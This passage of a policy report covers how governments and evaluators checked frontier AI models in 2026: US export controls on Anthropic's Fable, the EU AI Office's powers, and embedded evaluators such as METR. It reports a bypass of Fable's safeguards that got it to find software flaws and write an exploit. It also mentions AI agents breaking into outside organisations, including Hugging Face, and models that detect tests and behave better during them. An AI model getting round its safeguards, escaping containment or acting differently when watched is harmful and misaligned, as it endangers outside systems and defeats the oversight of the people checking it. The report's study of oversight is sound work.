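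The trouble began with Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get past the safeguards, according to the Politico report *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to point out weaknesses in software, and in one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

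The next morning Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model, then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of that day. An official describes hours of fruitless talks that started early in the day, while someone at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. Dario Amodei took part in three calls with senior officials. A senior White House official later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

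Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

Amodei and officials disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Amodei argued on the calls that Amazon had found a narrow trick that opened one kind of behaviour and was much less serious than a universal jailbreak. Officials replied that it unlocked dangerous hacking ability, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small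 and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check the claim. A tester would first confirm that the bypass works, then give the same software to older models, and then try to extend the bypass to more harmful requests. The last step is the hardest. A bypass that exposes only trivial flaws today might expose much more after some skilled work.

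The administration also worried that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to the trade news site CyberScoop. The site mentions a second researcher who claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Adversaries probably could do the same, but it is unclear whether they would gain anything from it.

Another explanation is that officials were worried about Mythos rather than Fable. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group it was or how it got in. If this was the concern, a ban on foreign users makes more sense than it does as a response to Amazon's finding, and the argument about the bypass was partly irrelevant. Anthropic's public accounts discuss only the bypass.

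### Who decided, and what CAISI had tested

Formally, the decision was Lutnick's, since his department controls exports and he signed the letter. Transformer's reporters concluded that it resulted from a contest for influence among people close to Trump, including Bessent, Wiles, several business leaders and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks, and that Lutnick was less important. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives Lutnick a bigger part and describes the episode as restoring his standing in the administration. It also notes that Bessent was deeply involved, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

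None of the officials Politico named as joining the calls on 12 June was from CAISI. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and Transformer found that his office seems to have tested the model some days before. Transformer describes the centre as only "peripherally involved" in the decision. Transformer wants a stronger CAISI, so it has some reason to stress how badly the government treated the centre, but Politico's list fits its account.

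Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a House committee a different account in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, assesses models. S&P Global (2026) also reports him saying that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

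Kessler's answer is weaker than it sounds. He identified CAISI as the office that evaluates models, but in the exchanges that S&P Global reports, he did not say what it had found or that anyone had read its findings before Lutnick signed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing an evaluation by Kessler's bureau, but Kessler later said that models are evaluated outside the bureau. The bureau may have weighed the risk of misuse abroad and taken the technical facts from CAISI, but no published document confirms this.

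A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". If the NSA examined the bypass and found it dangerous, the decision had some expert backing, though not from CAISI. But the NSA had at most about a day, and the official did not say whether it had compared Fable with weaker models, which was the main point in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision rested on neither a formal test nor an agreed threshold. The order of 2 June had given the NSA until August to set a threshold, so the lack of one is not surprising.

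CAISI had a larger role once the models were offline. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and on Monday Fall held technical meetings with the company and other officials. Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, which also involved the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One person told Axios that there were scores of meetings, involving far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need. Axios reports that personality clashes and poor communication made the dispute worse.

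Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

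CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the original safeguards before 12 June, its findings weighed against the decision, and officials either did not see them or did not accept them. But Anthropic gives no date for the tests. CAISI could not publish its own account, so the public has to rely on Anthropic, the company under scrutiny, for CAISI's assessment of the safeguards.

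### GPT-5.6 and a licence in all but name

OpenAI learned from what had happened to Anthropic and showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 in advance. At their request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman told users that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Transformer found that CAISI again played only a peripheral part in both the delay and the approval.

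Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that decline. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product for refusing one. Kessler came close to confirming Conner's point in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

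Ball, who is far more sympathetic to the labs, had reached the same view by June. In Hyperdimensional he called the order a de facto licensing system and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The description is probably fair, since a critic of the administration and a former member of its staff agree on it.

Unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published that October on the legal website Lawfare, noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments. A lab therefore cannot look up the standard its model has to meet. If the model fails, the lab cannot easily show that the government applied a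 different standard to a rival.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits a chatbot poorly, because the answers that might be dangerous do not exist until somebody asks for them, and Kessler's bureau has itself said that potential access does not count. Putting the models on the list of controlled goods would have been simpler, but in May 2025 Trump's officials rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for them.

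### Ignored experts or an unreliable state

A critic of the expertise argument can say that the government had the experts and ignored them. CAISI had some of the best people outside the labs, access to the model and recent test results, but nobody in the government or at the labs had a legal duty to listen to it. On this view, politics and CAISI's lack of authority were to blame. Britain's AISI lends this view some support, since it also lacks legal powers but works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators.

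This reading probably understates how few resources CAISI had. About 30 people had to cover five American labs and a growing number of Chinese models. They could hardly have reproduced Amazon's bypass, compared it with older models and tried to extend it in the one day between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. Even a president eager for CAISI's advice might have had to decide without it. Some of the shortage that the expertise argument describes was therefore real, though more money can reduce it.

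A supporter of the labs can instead argue from the same events that the government looks like a poor choice to manage the risk, given how it treated its own experts. It removed the head of its testing centre after four days, stopped the centre's reports, and then took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a flaw that it would describe to the maker only verbally. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that any official checkpoint for models would become a tool of political power. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's writers could not tell whether concern about safety or dislike of the company led to the June decision.

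If the United States cannot use expertise well, other countries can only partly make up for it. Britain has a better record, but the US government has already interrupted AISI's access to new American models once.

But this argument is about whether politicians are trustworthy, and it would apply however much expertise CAISI had. It gives no reason to think that the labs will handle the risk well. They can sideline their own experts too, usually with less publicity. OpenAI's leaders, for example, were slow to learn how serious the agents' message board was. Someone who distrusts the White House could just as well favour court review of its decisions, or an agency that the president cannot easily control. Even Anthropic, the company with the most to complain about, repeated in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent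 process grounded in technical facts.

The officials also deserve some defence, because it can make sense to act before the evidence is complete. Suppose that withdrawing Fable cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million, and that a serious attack using the bypass would have cost $50 billion. On those figures, the withdrawal was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than

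$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 1 percentage point.

If attackers could do the same things with older models, as Anthropic's tests suggest, withdrawing Fable barely lowered the chance. A reduction of one percentage point is easy to believe if the bypass would have given attackers access to much of what Mythos can do. The decision depended on this technical question, which CAISI's staff were well suited to answer, so a cautious government needs them as much as one that wants to leave the labs alone.

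CAISI's dated records on Fable 5 would best show what part its testers played in the government's decision. If they told senior officials before 12 June that the safeguards were strong and the bypass minor, the government ignored its experts. If they had not had time to examine the bypass, the problem was a lack of capacity. If they called the bypass dangerous, the decision was better founded than its critics think, and Anthropic's summary of CAISI's views is incomplete. The NSA's assessment matters for the same reasons. Congress could demand both, and could read them in private if they contain secrets.

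Even a full record of what happened in June would cover only one decision, made in a hurry about a company the administration disliked. A better test would compare CAISI's findings with the government's decisions over many models, ideally after a law had required officials to explain in writing any decision that went against CAISI's advice. If decisions then followed the findings, the main fault in 2026 was that CAISI had no fixed role in the process. If officials kept overruling its staff, and did so more often for companies out of favour, the distrust of the state would be justified.

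If the government ignores its experts for a few years, it may lose them, and the labs' supporters would then be right that it has none. Specialists who took a large pay cut to influence decisions have little reason to stay if nobody listens. The Associated Press mentions departures from CAISI, and Axios reported in June that a senior adviser to Cairncross was leaving, which further depleted the White House's technical expertise.

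### Judges who come from the labs

Giving CAISI more power would also make any bias among its staff more serious. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them. Burns came from Anthropic and Christiano from OpenAI. Former employees may own shares in their old company, have friends there or hope to return. They may also be too hard on its rivals, or on the company itself if they left after a quarrel.

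The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are for officials to sell their shares, as Ian Hogarth did at AISI, and to stay out of decisions about a former employer. A small team can manage without the excluded staff if the rule is narrow. Suppose 10 of CAISI's 30 people had come from the five labs, two from each. Excluding former Anthropic employees from a test of an Anthropic model would remove two people, while also excluding anyone who had worked for a competitor would remove all ten, probably including most of those who know how to get a model to perform at its best.

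After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, a "significant" amount of computing power, and tests and tools that the government could also use on other companies. This would be useful to an office with $15 million a year. But a lab now has a reason to prefer a low score in hacking tests, because a high one can delay a launch, and its staff would help decide how rigorous the tests are. A lab that supplies tests for the whole industry could also, without any bad intention, choose ones that suit its own models. CAISI could reduce these risks by accepting the computing power and access while keeping its own staff in charge of designing the tests and writing up the results, though it would need enough people to do both.

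Amazon also had an interest in the matter. As an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose from the withdrawal, which makes its warning more credible, but it also sells its own AI models. Amazon's motives would have mattered much less if an independent tester had had time to repeat its experiment. Publishing the results would also have helped, because other researchers could have checked them for bias.

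Burns's background was a fair reason to keep him away from tests of Anthropic's models, but removing him altogether did not make the government less dependent on the company. Two months later, when officials needed to understand how Fable's safeguards worked and how to improve them, they had to rely on the technical staff Anthropic sent to Washington.

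## The EU AI Office and the legal power to demand information

AISI and CAISI can test only the models that labs choose to give them, but in the European Union labs are legally required to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from the companies behind the most capable models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. It acts through its AI Office, set up in 2024. Europe is therefore the best place to see how far legal power can make up for a shortage of expertise.

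### What the law allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that any harm they do could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models now pass easily. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

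Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documents that a provider must keep by law, along with anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. A provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if its lawyers wrote them.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents leave the matter unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisers. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can require the provider to give them access to the model.

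Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), testers may get the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access the lab's own employees have. The Commission can also make the lab switch off its logs so the lab cannot see which weaknesses the testers are looking for. AISI's access is narrower, and it has to ask labs, which can refuse.

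The same rules require the Commission to consider an outside expert's contracts with any lab over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against bias, but it will raise doubts about some of the best-qualified testers, because labs are their main customers.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can order a provider to meet particular duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also order the provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The law therefore makes technical skill a condition of using that power. In urgent cases, the July rules also allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an apparent breach of the Act.

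Fines come under Article 101. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For OpenAI, on its 2025 revenue, the maximum would be

3% × $13 billion = $390 million.

OpenAI spent that much about every four days in 2025. An order to withdraw its best model from Europe would probably hurt it far more.

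The duties on model providers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The powers over model providers still took effect in August 2026, as planned. The Commission's edition of the Act dated 27 July 2026 marks the package's changes and shows none in Articles 91 and 92.

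### The lab writes and the office reviews

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it obeys the law, and companies that do not sign have to show this in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

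Under that chapter, a lab first writes a framework for managing risk across all its models. For each new model, it then has to consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It usually also has to bring in independent testers. The lab puts its evidence and reasoning into a report, which it normally sends to the AI Office before release. The lab does not need the Office's approval to release the model, but the Office can question the report and use its other powers if the answers are poor.

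A system like this forces a lab to write down its reasons, which OpenAI apparently did not have to do for anyone outside the company in July. But the lab still writes both the standard and the report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. A lab decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that outsiders can at least see which ones each lab made. The list would help people compare labs, but not decide how much risk the public should bear.

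California relies on disclosure, with much weaker enforcement powers than the EU's. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, an area where the EU's powers are in doubt. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But it creates no state testing body and gives the state no power to examine a model. California can punish a lab for breaking its published promises, but depends on journalists, researchers and whistleblowers to notice when those promises are too weak.

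### Staff, advisers and outside help

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Most of the office's staff do other work, such as promoting the use of AI. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety team at 36, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament in June that it had more than 40. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, says most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

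The safety team is therefore only slightly larger than CAISI and well under half the size of AISI's technical staff, though it has far more legal power than either. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Czech site AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks want 160 people by 2030. With the new posts, the two teams together would have about 110 people in 2027, which would make the think tanks' target look fairly modest.

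Pay is a harder problem for the Office than for AISI. The new jobs are contract posts, which EU staff rules put on fixed pay scales with no equivalent of AISI's large technical allowance. The top of the scale is well below AISI's £145,000, although the gap is narrower because EU staff pay no national income tax. The contracts are also temporary, so staff may leave for a lab, as they may at AISI.

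The Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, covering tools for testing agents and the risks named in the code. This is much less than AISI's £66 million a year, but it would pay for many tests at the prices AISI has published.

The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. A majority of the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a model, which allows the Office to demand documents, run an evaluation or request measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also start a request for information if a third of its members back it. The members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Hjalmar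 Wijk, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents. Any government would find it hard to assemble a better group. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, also advises the Office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Most members of this panel are at least as expert as a lab's staff, but they advise the office alongside other jobs and don't work with a model every day. The panel helps most with questions that a few experienced people can answer in a meeting, such as whether a lab has chosen the right tests, and less with running those tests.

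### The first four months

The Hugging Face break-in became public 12 days before the Office could use its new powers. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. If so, the duty to report serious incidents did not work as intended.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

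On 11 September, after more news about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the labs to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

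By mid-October the Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Virkkunen said that month that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

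In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. In these two cases the Commission had used the mildest of its powers and had not yet tested a model, ordered a change or fined anyone.

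The Act may not cover most of the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The Commission's clearest legal case may therefore concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale but played the smaller part. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act reaches that far.

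More engineers would not close this gap, because it comes from the legal definition. The legislators who wrote it assumed that a model becomes dangerous to others when a company releases it, and events in the summer of 2026 proved them wrong. A lab's supporters could fairly call that a failure of expertise in government, but legislators elsewhere had already seen the problem, since SB 53 covers some of the risk from internal use.

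Politics may be slowing the Office too. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible costs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

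### Can the office judge what it receives?

The European system suggests a reply to the expertise argument. If a lab has to explain why its model is safe, it passes its knowledge to the regulator. The regulator then needs enough skill to question the explanation, which takes much less than building the model. Similarly, a tax inspector can find errors in a company's accounts without being able to run the company.

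OpenAI's accident of 20 September illustrates this reply. OpenAI's safety case wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Any careful reader could have asked what evidence supported that assumption and what would happen if it were false, especially after July. A competent official could have asked these questions in an afternoon, even though OpenAI's best engineers might have needed several weeks to answer them properly.

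Other weaknesses are harder to spot. Suppose a lab tests its model with the kind of low token limit that AISI found misleading, and reports that the model can manage only short hacking tasks. The report would contain nothing false, and an official who had never run such a test would see nothing wrong with it. The counter-reply is that a regulator that cannot tell a good safety argument from a bad one only receives documents it cannot evaluate. It may make matters worse, because the public will assume that somebody has checked. Aviation has had a version of this problem for decades, since regulators leave much of the checking to the manufacturers' own staff.

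Fines do not remove the need for skill either. If cutting a month of tests would earn OpenAI an extra $100 million, and the fine would be the full $390 million, then a company that cared only about money would cut the tests unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above

$100 million ÷ $390 million ≈ 26%.

An office that understood one bad report in ten would not deter such a company. The threat of withdrawal lowers the share the office would need to understand, because a company that is caught faces a harsher penalty, but no penalty works if the regulator never notices a bad report.

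In November, The Future Society and other groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what labs report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results and the computing power a lab has used. The signatories want stronger enforcement, so they are not arguing on the labs' behalf.

The record so far supports the reply as far as asking questions is concerned. A team of about 70 recognised that the documents from two of the world's most advanced labs were inadequate and kept asking for more. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote that the Office had "done its homework", but he also sells help with answering such requests, which gives him some reason to make them sound demanding. The questions cover sensible subjects, though by October anyone who had read OpenAI's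 account of the Hugging Face break-in would have known to ask about containment.

There is much less evidence that the Office can judge the answers. It has not published an example of a mistake it found in a lab's safety argument, and The New York Times reported that it was still building the technical know-how for enforcement. METR's staff and their colleague from Redwood Research finished their study of OpenAI's agents in August, whereas the Office was still reading the labs' replies in December. The comparison is a little unfair, because a finding that leads to a fine has to withstand a court challenge. But frontier models change so quickly that a correct judgement made six months late may concern a model nobody uses any more.

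The Commission could get a better answer by running an evaluation under Article 92, particularly on a point where a lab has already given its own result. It would not have to wait for its new staff, because the July rules allow it to appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It could ask Wijk to examine the records that OpenAI kept out of his first investigation, this time with the power to demand them. It would first have to decide whether he is independent enough for the job, given METR's dealings with OpenAI.

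## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, while the EU's AI Office was requesting documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies were letting outside specialists into their offices. These embedded evaluators come from outside bodies and work inside a lab with almost as much access as an employee. If much of what the labs know is hard to write down, sending people to learn it in person should work better than asking for reports. But evaluators can enter only with a lab's permission and on terms acceptable to the lab.

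### Stronger models that the public never sees

Labs often use new models internally long before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that Anthropic's August 2026 report calls only Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A tester who had seen only the two Mythos models would have underestimated how much of Anthropic's research an AI could already do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was too dangerous or because it was specialised for internal tasks.

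Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst accidents could happen while a lab is still using the model internally, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, models can increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them. An evaluator inside the lab can check records of the model's ordinary work, where there is less to suggest a test.

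Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more embedded work, but the events of July 2026 support the first two reasons. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol just before its launch would not have revealed the unreleased model behind most of the attack or the decision to let the run continue after an alarm.

Evaluators can get access to unreleased models without working inside the lab. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four labs provided their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each lab then approved what METR could disclose. But with this method, evaluators see only what the lab thinks to send. METR had this problem in August, when the first set of transcripts it received from OpenAI was incomplete. Its staff noticed the gaps partly because they were working on site.

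### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. The first evaluator the company named was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's annual funding. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared fund or the government. Neither source of funding is available yet.

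Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This makes it both a supplier and a major customer of the company it evaluates, and a harsh report could damage both relationships. Anthropic would also find it awkward to lose such a customer, which might give Accenture some freedom, but much less than it would have if it did no business with the lab.

The agreement with METR is stricter about independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that evaluators should hold no shares in the lab and should not depend on it financially. It also announces that METR's team has begun receiving employee-like access. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports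 that six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic has no veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), though the company can require METR to remove some confidential information. This is a real improvement on the terms of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have blocked that review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but under those terms, readers of a favourable review could not be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

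Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face. No law required Anthropic to let any of them in, and it could ask them to leave.

### What METR has found there

METR publicly criticised Anthropic before it had employee-like access to the company. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, using some private material, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism did not end the relationship, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later. However, the criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate because it did not delay any product.

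A much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research came out in November. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

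The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of one person's time.

At METR's advertised salaries, that is about $150,000 to $270,000 in base pay. Any government that runs an AI institute could afford it, so cost did not prevent such a study from happening earlier.

METR's main measure was an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is less firm than Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) suggests in describing development at around twice the speed of a year earlier. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4, which could mean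 that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain too.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. It also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. About nine of the study's eleven weeks fell before the October announcement, so it does not fully test the new arrangement.

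The clearest benefit of access came from METR reading the private version of a report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

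Anthropic's public sentence was not false, and an AI Office official who received only that sentence would have had no reason to question it, however good an engineer she was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because it concerns whether the lab should have started taking extra care, and the lab has an obvious interest in the answer.

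The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This worry is sensible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every rival. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than AISI's readers know about the reports AISI keeps private.

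Still, a reader who used to have to trust Anthropic now has to trust METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, sees this as a problem for the whole field. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have little to "verify" or "audit" against. A short certificate might be enough if experts agreed on a method, but until they do, other researchers need to see the evidence to debate what it means, and redaction prevents that. Giving the full report to a public body with its own specialists would partly solve the problem. The European Commission, for instance, could already ask for it under the AI Act.

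### OpenAI's four pilots

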